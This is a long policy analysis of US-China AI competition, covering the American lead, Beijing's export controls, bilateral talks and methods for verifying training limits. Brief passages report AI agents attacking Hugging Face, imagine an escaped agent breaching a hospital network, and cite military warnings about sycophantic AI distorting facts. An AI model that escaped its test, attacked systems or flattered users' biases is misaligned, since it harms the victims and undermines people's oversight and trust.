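Amodei hopes that slowing down could gain "an extra year or two" before AI becomes critically dangerous. A lead of seven months, roughly the average that Epoch AI measured, is too short to provide that by itself. If American labs cut their pace in half while Chinese labs continue at full speed, the Chinese labs catch up after 14 months, and by then the Americans have delayed their own progress by only seven months. The possible delay grows quickly if Chinese labs slow down as well.

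| Chinese pace, if American labs halve theirs | Months until China catches up | Delay gained by then |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 14 | 7 months |
| Three quarters | 28 | 14 months |
| Half | Never | No limit |

For the United States to gain a full year, Chinese labs would have to slow by about a fifth. ChinaTalk gives reasons to think they might, even without an agreement. The Institute for Progress calculated that America's compute should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation lets Chinese labs close about half of it. Chinese labs also benefit from following because they can read about methods that American labs have already tested and buy older training data at a discount. If American labs slow down, Chinese labs have less to learn from them. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on American labs would reduce the lead but probably not eliminate it.

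These estimates rest on little evidence, as ChinaTalk acknowledges, and much of it comes from DeepSeek's experiments with small models. They also reveal a conflict in Amodei's plan. Anthropic says its new safeguards may have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. If that lasts, the American lead should grow, and the United States could give up more of it for the sake of caution. But Chinese labs would also depend less on American models, so an American slowdown would slow them less, and each month of caution would use up more of the lead.

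A lead doesn't guarantee caution. Several people in Washington told Qian that stricter limits on China would make them more comfortable with slowing AI development at home, but when she asked how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Sacks thought a lead of six to nine months was too small to permit a slowdown. A few months later, Trump claimed a lead of a year or more and still opposed slowing down. If a short lead means that every month counts and a long one is too valuable to risk, there will always be a reason to wait. Qian thinks "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI development.

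The original Manhattan Project partly supports her argument. The United States began it largely out of fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By the end of 1944, Allied intelligence had found that the Germans were nowhere near one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos when he learned this, but nearly everyone else stayed, and the army tested a bomb the following July. The United States was still at war with Japan, so the original fear was no longer the only reason to continue. Projects that large often gain other reasons to continue.

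In 2026 the lead is also divided among competing companies. If Anthropic slowed down alone, OpenAI or Google would overtake it long before DeepSeek did, and Anthropic would have given up its position without making anyone more careful. Amodei's second step is meant to solve this, but competitors who agree to limit their progress may be breaking antitrust law. He says the companies would need the government's support, but the president has told them to win.

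## How does Beijing see American policy and American AI?

Chinese officials have heard American leaders say that the United States must win in AI, but in their account, the United States is already ahead and uses national security as an excuse to stop other countries from catching up.

### "Overstretching" national security

On 17 November 2026, the day after the Commerce Department published its rule on rented chips, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that Washington had repeatedly overstretched the concept of national security. According to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), he also accused it of "long-arm jurisdiction", Beijing's term for American laws that bind foreigners outside the United States, such as a Malaysian data-centre owner with Chinese customers.

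Guo had made a similar complaint in January 2025 about the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule. SHINE's *China to take actions to safeguard interests against US AI restrictions* quotes him calling AI "a shared asset of all humanity" and accusing Washington of sorting countries into a hierarchy. This argument is somewhat persuasive outside China because the rule treated most countries worse than a few close allies.

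Beijing is in a weak position to object in principle that another country defines security too broadly, because Xi's own "holistic" concept of national security, which he introduced in 2014, covers culture, ecology and the economy as well as defence.

Chinese spokespeople use nearly the same words about every American restriction. Mao Ning did so in October when discussing the order against DeepSeek, according to The Straits Times' *China opposes ban on use of DeepSeek by US government agencies*. These statements show that Beijing objects, but not how much harm it expects.

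Chen Hong of East China Normal University said the chip rule was hasty and reflected domestic pressure and "departmental power struggles", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. The public quarrel in Trump's cabinet supports his view. If Chinese officials agree with Chen, they probably see American policy as less of a master plan, but they also have less reason to trust any one department's promises. However, state media choose which scholars to quote, and would be unlikely to quote one who found the rule reasonable.

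### What Beijing's plans ask for

In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, that China should be self-reliant in AI and concentrate on applications. That August the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan, which covers science, industry, consumer goods, public services, government and international cooperation. The plan aims for more than 70 per cent of the relevant users to have adopted new smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030. These targets are loose, since a phone with a built-in assistant might count. The plan sets no target for building AGI.

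The plan also supports open-source AI. Chinese labs gain users and outside developers by publishing their weights, and Beijing can present itself as more generous than Washington. Premier Li Qiang made that case in July 2025, warning that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, published the same day, calls for shared infrastructure, help for developing countries and a central role for the United Nations.

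Beijing wants independence in chips. The Party's recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan call for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in semiconductors and a few other technologies. The state's third national chip fund, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion. A national AI fund launched in early 2025 has 60 billion yuan. Through these two funds, Beijing has announced far more money for chips, which may take many years to pay off, than for AI companies.

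### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Americans who favour a race often assume that China's leaders are already racing, and part of the evidence for this depends on how a Chinese phrase is translated. In April 2023 the Politburo said that China should attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT, and translating it as "AGI" makes the Politburo sound much more like Silicon Valley.

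The heads of some Chinese labs have stated their aims more clearly. Liang Wenfeng said in 2024 that DeepSeek's goal was AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that AGI would be only a beginning and the ultimate goal was superintelligence. A year later Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). But Wu made his remarks about superintelligence at a conference for Alibaba's cloud computing business, and neither he nor Liang sets the Communist Party's goals.

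Chinese AI companies also lack the budgets to match their ambitions. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. Microsoft had just announced plans to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in one financial year. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that by 20 October 2026 no released Chinese model was estimated to have used 10^26 operations in training, and that the largest had used about a fifth of that.

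A shortage of chips doesn't rule out a secret project. If an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours, or 58 days with 50,000 H100s. The Chinese government could probably assemble that many chips if it took them from companies. Doing many such runs, with all the experiments they require, would be much harder while Chinese businesses were also trying to adopt AI widely.

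Beijing's treatment of Nvidia is better evidence. Chinese officials limited purchases of the H200, but a government that expected superintelligence to decide the balance of power within two or three years would buy every good chip it could. They also let labs publish the weights of their strongest models, which a government would be unlikely to allow if it saw those models as future weapons. Both choices make sense for a government that wants its own chip industry and wide use of AI, and is willing to go more slowly to get them.

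The public evidence therefore suggests that the leadership's main aim for now is adoption, though some labs plainly want more. The leaders could change their minds, perhaps if an American breakthrough frightened them. Adoption alone could also be a problem for Washington, because better factories and a better-equipped army could shift the balance of power towards China even if it never built superintelligence.

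| American policy | If Beijing is racing to superintelligence | If Beijing mainly wants adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting chips | Could delay a dangerous breakthrough | Slows ordinary business and encourages Chinese chipmaking |
| A crash programme | Could win, or provoke sabotage | Could start the race it was meant to win |
| Slowing American labs | Could hand China the lead unless both sides can verify restraint | Costs less, and may calm Beijing |
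| Faster adoption at home | Helps little if the race is short | Addresses the main competition |

### The same fear from the other side

American officials worry that the Chinese state can use whatever a Chinese company builds, and Chinese officials make almost the same complaint about American companies. In March 2026, after reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted access to companies' AI, Defence Ministry spokesman Jiang Bin accused Washington of giving AI too much influence over decisions about war. According to TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*, he opposed using a lead in AI to seek "absolute military dominance" and warned of a future like *The Terminator*. *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, an August 2026 Bloomberg report in The Business Times, cites Wu Xinbo, who directs American studies at Fudan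 University, on Chinese concern that American AI companies could share customers' data with their government or military.

Jiang wants people to keep control of weapons, but his government is also building military AI. *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military* (Varma, 2026) reports that Xi called in July for more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and for an "intelligent military system". *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) describes the PLA's most ambitious goal as matching or exceeding the American military by mid-century. A Pentagon planner could read that goal as a threat, much as Jiang reads American talk of dominance.

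Chinese military writers also discuss whether AI favours attack, which would make a security dilemma worse. Yuan (2026) cites an article by Guo Cuiping and Liu Meijun whose title says that military AI "reshapes the offense-defense balance of modern warfare". If both armies believe that AI favours the attacker, each will have more reason to fear the other's preparations, whether or not the belief is true.

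PLA writers worry about their own systems too. *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the *PLA Daily*, the army's newspaper, warned that AI models may alter facts to suit a user's biases. A commander who already expected an American attack could then get an analysis that supported that belief. The newspaper has long said that AI can't replace commanders, but Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, thinks that promise may no longer hold.

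Journal articles are uncertain evidence of what the PLA is doing. Stokes (2024) told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission that China's military uses of AI were still "shrouded in secrecy". CSET tried to get past official slogans by reading 59 journal articles from 2020 to 2022, in which officers, engineers and academics described obstacles to Chinese military AI. Researchers who admit problems are more believable than spokesmen who boast, but they may also be seeking funding, and they can complain about technical difficulties more safely than they can question Xi's strategy. The articles also predate most of the large language models that now worry both governments.

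Chinese reactions to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected defenders in April 2026, show more clearly how an American safety measure can look threatening. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* translated reactions from Chinese analysts and technology media, few of whom loudly doubted Anthropic's claims about the model's abilities. One concern was that Project Glasswing, the programme for these defenders, put China at a disadvantage because American companies would learn about flaws in widely used software before Chinese ones did. Nobody in Beijing could be sure that American spies wouldn't learn about them too.

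By August, officials in Beijing feared that someone could use Mythos as a weapon against China and asked why Anthropic wouldn't give China access for ordinary purposes, according to Bloomberg's unnamed sources. In September, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, cited Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) notes that Chen didn't claim anyone had used either model against China.

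Chen listed political security as the first risk, ahead of hacking, and warned that "hostile forces" could use AI to spread rumours and stir up opposition. American restraint in military or cyber AI would do little to ease that fear, because a Chinese citizen with a Chinese model could cause the same problem.

### Beijing's own export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. This was still a proposal in early December, when the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer published *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). But a requirement that companies register before transferring any of the listed technologies abroad took effect at once.

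The Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) counts six AI technologies that the ministries want to ban from export and 17 that would need a licence. The proposed bans cover models trained on "core data" (China's term for its most sensitive data) and certain tools for writing malicious code, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

The licence requirement would cover the weights, source code and training methods of a large model that meets any of three conditions:

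- its training took at least 10^26 operations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks among the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety.

President Biden used the first threshold in a 2023 executive order, and no released Chinese model is known to have reached it. The second already covers Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two Alibaba models, by ChinaTalk's count. The difference comes from how Chinese labs save compute. Many of their models use only a small share of their parameters for each token, and a common estimate of training compute is six times the parameters in use, multiplied by the number of training tokens. By that estimate, training a model with 2.8 trillion parameters on 30 trillion tokens would take about 5 × 10^26 operations if it used all its parameters for each token, but only about 1.8 × 10^25, well below the first threshold, if it used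 100 billion.

The proposal would restrict open models much less than these conditions suggest. It doesn't cover technology that is already public, and new open-source releases would qualify for automatic licences. The ministries would also let labs serve foreign customers through an app or API without a licence, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. Moonshot could therefore publish a model worldwide under an automatic licence, but might need a full licence to give the same weights privately to one foreign company. Controls like these wouldn't keep open models away from foreign criminals.

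IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, also relays a state media account that said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and completed open-source releases. Officials evidently wanted to reassure developers. But the government also learns from registration what a lab is about to release, and officials could later stop granting every licence automatically.

China's Commerce Ministry says it wants to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, Global Times reports in *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. In published answers to journalists, the ministry calls the revision of the export controls routine and says it isn't aimed at any country. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura told Bloomberg that it was "more than routine maintenance". ChinaTalk sees the revision as an effort to protect intellectual property and state security, and points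 to Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, but Beijing had the deal reversed. Under the new rules, a similar sale would need an export licence.

### Which moves answered an American one?

If a security dilemma explains China's policy, many Chinese measures should follow American ones that alarmed Beijing. The table lists some of the main cases.

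| Chinese move | Earlier American move | Was it an answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip fund (2014) and AI plan (2017) | No broad controls on AI chips yet | Mostly planned for China's own reasons |
| Export controls on algorithms, August 2020 | Trump's threat to ban TikTok | Very probably |
| Ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the US, 3 December 2024 | New chip controls the day before | Yes, though clearly prepared in advance |
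| Wide controls on rare earths, 9 October 2025 | Controls on subsidiaries of blacklisted firms, 29 September | Yes, though probably drafted earlier |
| Countermeasures of 5 August 2026 | Import limits on drones, robots and other goods | Yes, by Beijing's own account |
| Proposed AI export controls, October 2026 | Several, including chip controls | Only partly, if at all |
| Robot export licences, announced 30 November 2026 | Ban on new foreign robot models, July | Possibly |

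The countermeasures of August 2026 are the clearest case. China's Commerce Ministry said it had no choice but to respond to measures from the Federal Communications Commission and the Department of Homeland Security. It tightened controls on drone-related exports, sanctioned seven American companies and opened a security investigation that could cover printers and copiers, according to a notice from the Japanese export-control body CISTEC, *米連邦通信委員会（FCC）等による措置に対する中国の一連の対抗措置* (2026).

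The robot controls are harder to classify. UA.News' *China to restrict exports of robots and components from December 29* (2026) says the ministry justified them on national security grounds. They came after American action against foreign robots and two weeks after the rule on rented chips. But China makes many robot parts more cheaply than anyone else, so it had a reason to guard the technology anyway.

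A Chinese measure that closely follows an American one may not be a response to it. Xi announced his Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, the day after the United States tightened its chip controls, but he did so at an international forum that China had planned long before. The Global AI Governance Action Plan appeared three days after Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, but at an annual conference in Shanghai. Chinese officials also have reasons to present their measures as responses, because a government that retaliates looks less aggressive than one that acts first.

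Even genuine retaliation doesn't quite fit the theory of the security dilemma, because Beijing cuts off minerals to pressure Washington into withdrawing American controls, not to protect itself from American chips. It will lift its own controls in exchange, and has already suspended several. The Commerce Ministry notice *公布调整实施商务部公告2024年第46号的决定* (2025) suspended the ban on gallium and related materials until 27 November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures' in the face of new AI GPU rental* gives November 2027 as the end date, so Beijing may have extended the suspension.

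The theory fits China's chip policy better. Beijing wanted its own chip industry before 2022, but American controls gave it a stronger reason to hurry and to distrust Nvidia as a supplier. Americans then see a new Chinese chip factory as evidence that China is preparing for a long contest, which strengthens the case for more controls. Washington can't easily reverse this with a concession, as its offer of the H200 showed.

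Whether Beijing retaliates depends partly on what the United States does next. The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures over the November chip rule, but only if the United States insisted "on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, would probably be a "pretty big red line". Beijing could respond to such a law by letting its old rare earth controls return when the truce on them expires on 10 January 2027.

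## Can the two governments agree on limits while they compete?

Trump and Xi met in May, September and November 2026 and discussed AI each time, while each government tightened its own controls. They are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They have agreed to keep talking and to warn each other about accidents. American officials say the two leaders have also agreed on something more important, human involvement in military decisions, but nothing else made public so far confirms this.

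### What the two governments have put in writing

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The two sides published separate summaries and announced no agreement.

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They signed nothing, but each government included the commitment in its own account of the meeting. Two months earlier, China had declined to endorse a similar passage in a declaration that about 60 countries supported at a conference in Seoul. China was apparently more willing to make this promise to the United States than to join a text other countries had drafted.

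The Trump administration returned to AI talks with China in May 2026. After Trump's state visit to Beijing, a Chinese spokesman confirmed that the governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). In September both governments published nearly identical statements of the result, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints together. They set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to create a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The main difference is that the Americans wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese wrote "AI".

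Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a November speech that he expected the two countries to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that a week later, public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

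### Four accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi proposed that the two countries coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The article reports agreement only on drawing up an action plan for relations in general, and doesn't mention military decisions.

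The same day, Trump told the APEC leaders' meeting that he opposed any global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A day later he told reporters in Washington that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us", as quoted in KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). These statements are compatible if he accepts rules that two governments write and rejects rules from an international body. But he gave no details, and he told Fox News that he wouldn't accept regulation that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value".

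Bessent made the most specific claim, in a CNBC interview on 20 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as saying the presidents agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He also said AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions".

A rule about "any" military decision would cover more than one about "major" actions. For example, a warship's Phalanx gun can detect an incoming missile and shoot it down without waiting for a sailor's approval, which would break the first rule but probably not the second. The Pentagon would find the first rule very hard to accept. In September its head, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*.

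The White House issued no readout on the day of the meeting, according to Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan*, and didn't answer Frudd's request for comment on the AI agreement. It published a fact sheet on the whole trip on 20 November, but KJZZ's report, updated the next day, says nobody had announced any details of the guardrails. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the military understanding would work.

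The two presidents issued a declaration with Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen. The American and Chinese versions differ only in how they translate Xi's title, according to Sinocism's *APEC meeting; Xi-Putin-Trump trilateral; Xi-Trump meeting; Conference on Aging* (2026). The declaration's four points cover UN reform, fuel supplies, officials' immunity from international courts, and nuclear war. The three powers promise a dialogue on nuclear risks, where AI in nuclear command would be an obvious subject, but The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that they set no date.

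| Meeting | Commitment | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | None | Two separate summaries |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans decide on nuclear use | Both governments' accounts |
| Washington, September 2026 | AI dialogue and incident channel | Nearly identical texts from both governments |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | "Joint guardrails" | Trump's remarks |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans involved in military decisions | Bessent's interview |

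Bessent may be describing the conversation accurately, because Xi had already accepted human control of nuclear weapons and his spokesmen have called for human control of weapons in general. But Washington has no Chinese text it could cite if a Chinese officer ignored the rule.

### What an incident channel would need

If an AI agent escaped from an American company's test and broke into a Chinese hospital's network, American officials could use the channel to explain the mistake and, more usefully, to tell the hospital how to stop the agent. The advice would be easier to believe than the explanation, because the hospital could check whether it works.

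The US and Chinese governments can only share information about AI incidents they know about. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first need a system requiring its AI companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to qualify, and appoint technical staff. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the threshold to be serious physical or economic harm.

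The attack on Hugging Face shows how slow a warning could be. OpenAI's agents attacked between 11 and 13 July, according to its technical report of August 2026. OpenAI realised on 20 July that the agents were probably its own, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. If the victim had been Chinese, the White House couldn't have sent a useful warning for a week, even with a perfect hotline.

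A warning also reveals something about a company's unreleased models, and a government could call a deliberate attack an accident. Neither problem makes the channel useless. Each government can decide how much to say and how much to believe, so the channel requires little trust and no inspectors.

### A rule for nuclear command

A rule that people must control nuclear weapons would be nearly impossible to verify. Neither government would let the other examine its command software, and an inspector who did see it couldn't be sure that nobody would change it afterward.

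Both governments have their own reasons to obey, however, since a president would not normally want a machine to start a war without him. A government might want more automation if it fears that an enemy could kill its leaders first. In the 1980s, for example, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that could help officers in a bunker launch a retaliatory strike if Moscow had been destroyed, though it still kept a human role.

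The Lima commitment doesn't cover warning and advisory software, but the two governments could tell each other in general terms where a person checks the software's output. They couldn't prove these descriptions true, but officers who had to explain their procedures might notice a weak point in them.

Bessent's wider rule has the same problem on a much larger scale. A drone that waits for an operator's approval looks exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update can turn one into the other.

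### Limits on releasing dangerous models

A promise not to publish the weights of models above some level of hacking skill would be much easier to check. Because the weights would be public, anyone could discover a violation within hours, and American and Chinese testers could download the model and run the same tests on it.

The two governments would need to agree on the tests first, and the exchange that Bessent described could be a start. A lab could also publish the digital fingerprint of the weights its government had tested, so that outsiders would notice any later change.

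Nobody can recall a published model, so the rule would have to deter labs with the threat of punishment at home, and each government would need the legal power to stop a release. China's proposed export licences could give Beijing that power, though the government currently plans to grant them automatically for open releases.

Such a rule would keep dangerous tools from criminals in both countries without limiting either army, which makes it more attractive to competing governments. But most of the leading open models are Chinese, so Beijing would give up more. It might want something in return, such as earlier warning of the software flaws that American models find.

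### Counting chips and watching data centres

A cap on training, which would ban training runs above a certain number of operations, would be the hardest agreement to verify because a country could break it in secret. Inspectors would need to know how many chips each country has, where they are and what they are being used for.

Inspectors could check declared chips with a small sample. Suppose a data centre declares 100,000 chips and has secretly moved 5 per cent of them elsewhere. If inspectors ask to see 90 chips chosen at random by serial number, the chance that all 90 are there is 0.95^90, or about 1 per cent.

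Sampling doesn't reveal undeclared chips. By the earlier estimate, a training run of 10^26 operations would take 50,000 H100s about 58 days. Grunewald and Fist's central estimate is that 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024. Inspectors would therefore also need factory production records, including those of Huawei's suppliers, and a way to trace past sales.

A large data centre is hard to hide because of the electricity it uses. An H100 chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so 50,000 of them need about 70 megawatts. Epoch AI already estimates the power of large American data centres from construction permits and from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images. But someone cheating could split the chips among fifty buildings that each used 1.4 megawatts and looked like ordinary server rooms. Slow connections between the buildings would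 make training less efficient but not impossible.

Inspectors can also learn little from power use about what the chips are doing. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then pause together to exchange results, so the site's power use rises and falls in a pattern. Operators have begun to smooth out these swings because the swings can damage the power grid, and that would also hide the pattern from inspectors. During reinforcement learning, the model generates so much text that the training can look very much like a chatbot serving customers.

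Other methods would use the chips themselves to show where they are. A trusted server could send a request to a chip, which would sign a reply with a secret key and send it back. The response time limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets the reply within 4 milliseconds of the request, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. It can't be in Beijing, because a reply from there would take about 30 milliseconds.

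A chip could save copies of the model's weights at intervals during training as evidence of what it has been used for, as Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023. The developer would hand over a record of the run. An inspector would pick a short stretch at random, repeat the computation on a trusted machine, and check that it led from one saved copy to the next. Because this machine would handle the developer's most valuable secrets, both sides would need to be sure that nothing could leak from it.

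The biggest obstacle to on-chip methods is deciding whose chips to trust. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking functions and "backdoors" in the H20, after American lawmakers had proposed requiring location checks on exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. American officials would surely be just as suspicious of a report from a Huawei chip.

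In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues at RAND describe six largely independent layers of verification. Only one relies on features built into the chips. Two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, which the two countries could in principle design together. The other three rely on people, such as protected whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI this way, but that much of the technology doesn't yet exist or hasn't been tested against a serious attempt to defeat it.

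A cap would also weaken as methods improved. If better methods make each chip three times as productive every year, as in the earlier example, then after four years a lab could use about 600 chips to do what takes 50,000 today. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of superintelligence, acknowledge this problem in a draft treaty of November 2025. The treaty would ban training above 10^24 operations, require monitoring of clusters of more than 16 H100s, and restrict some research into better methods. Monitoring clusters that small would mean inspecting many buildings, and a government would have to fear AI a great deal to accept that.

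| Agreement | What the other side could check | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Whether anyone calls and answers | Incidents that companies don't report |
| Human control of nuclear use | Almost nothing | Software inside command systems |
| No open release of dangerous models | Any publication | Closed models, military use, private transfers |
| Cap on training | Declared chips and large sites | Hidden chips, scattered sites, better methods |

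### What the sceptics expect, and what the Cold War suggests

Sceptics expect China to cheat, as the Soviet Union did on the Biological Weapons Convention. It signed the convention, which had no inspections, in 1972 and then ran a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, largely because it thought it didn't need them, so the Soviet cheating was alarming but didn't overturn the military balance. An unverified agreement is safest when it bans something a country would give up anyway, as an agreement to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons probably would.

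When the United States and the Soviet Union were less willing to trust each other's promises, they limited activities they could monitor themselves. In 1963 they banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside the other's territory. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on how many inspections a ban would need.

The 1972 SALT agreement limited missile launchers, which satellites could count, but not the number of warheads on each missile. Both sides then put more warheads on their missiles. A cap on the number of operations used to train an AI model could have a similar disadvantage, because it could push labs to develop better training methods.

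A stronger objection to the Cold War comparison is that AI violations could happen much faster. American satellites spotted a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, years before it could have worked, and Moscow admitted in 1989 that the radar broke a treaty. A secret training run might take two months, so inspectors who needed a year to prove a violation would be too late to stop it.

Another complaint is that Beijing doesn't use the channels it already has for talking to Washington. After an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001, the US ambassador struggled for hours to get Chinese officials to return his calls. China cancelled several military talks in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. In February 2023 its defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

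Some military channels are working again. The two militaries met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026 to discuss crisis communication, and held talks on maritime safety in Shanghai during the week of the Shenzhen summit, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). But these were scheduled meetings in a friendly period, and the earlier failures came during crises.

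The Moscow hotline worked better. During the 1967 war in the Middle East, American planes flew from a carrier to help the USS *Liberty*, which Israel had attacked in what its government called a mistake. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Soviet leaders why the planes were in the air. Both sides had good reason to communicate, whereas China's minister had little to gain from answering in 2023. An AI accident could be similar to the 1967 case, because the victim would want to know how to stop the intrusion. But a government whose AI agent has escaped may stay silent, hoping that nobody traces it.

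Sceptics also see talks as a way to delay American action. Events in 2026 offer some evidence for this, as a summit was never more than a few months away and the administration put off both the DeepSeek listing and tougher chip limits. But it published its rule on rented chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, so a summit doesn't always stop Washington from acting. By contrast, according to Asia Times (2026), some Chinese commentators said that Washington wanted the September talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand.

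Chris McGuire, who favours strict chip controls, told a panel covered by VOA that September's modest results may be close to the most the two governments can achieve. He thinks China is reluctant to accept limits because it is near enough to the frontier to believe it can catch up. He still values the talks as a way for each government to learn about the risks. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), written after the May summit, similarly predicts that talks will limit risks without resolving the main conflicts.

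### Do chip controls help or harm the talks?

Beijing has mostly kept talking to Washington after new American restrictions, which suggests that the restrictions don't make talks impossible. The United States tightened its chip controls in October 2023, and four weeks later Xi agreed with Biden to hold the talks that took place in Geneva. Xi also met Trump three days after the November 2026 rule. Disputes over Taiwan have done more damage to talks. In July 2024, China suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American arms sales to the island.

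Restrictions change what the talks are about. In the autumn of 2025, after Washington extended its blacklist to subsidiaries and Beijing restricted rare earths, the presidents spent much of their meeting in South Korea undoing both measures. The AI talks of September 2026 took place during trade consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Bessent is a leading American official in both. Officials who negotiate safety and tariffs together may be tempted to exchange concessions on one for concessions on the other.

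Bessent insists that the military agreement has "nothing to do with competition", but Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, describes American policy in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) as an attempt to manage risks jointly while keeping the technological advantage. Which of them is right hardly matters for an incident channel, because a warning helps both countries whoever is ahead. It matters much more for a cap on training, which would lock in China's disadvantage unless the United States offered something in return, most obviously access to chips.

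The export controls have some value as leverage, because Washington can offer to ease them in negotiations. They also help with verifying an agreement, because exporters now have to find out who uses the chips in foreign data centres. McGuire's figures suggest that China's own factories still make few enough chips for a count to be practical, which would also make verification easier.

But the export controls also give Chinese companies a reason to hide the chips that inspectors would need to count. A lab that declared 20,000 smuggled chips would be admitting that its suppliers had broken American law, and it might lose those suppliers. An honest count would therefore need an amnesty for past smuggling. Congress would probably resist that after months of hearings about Nvidia and Megaspeed.
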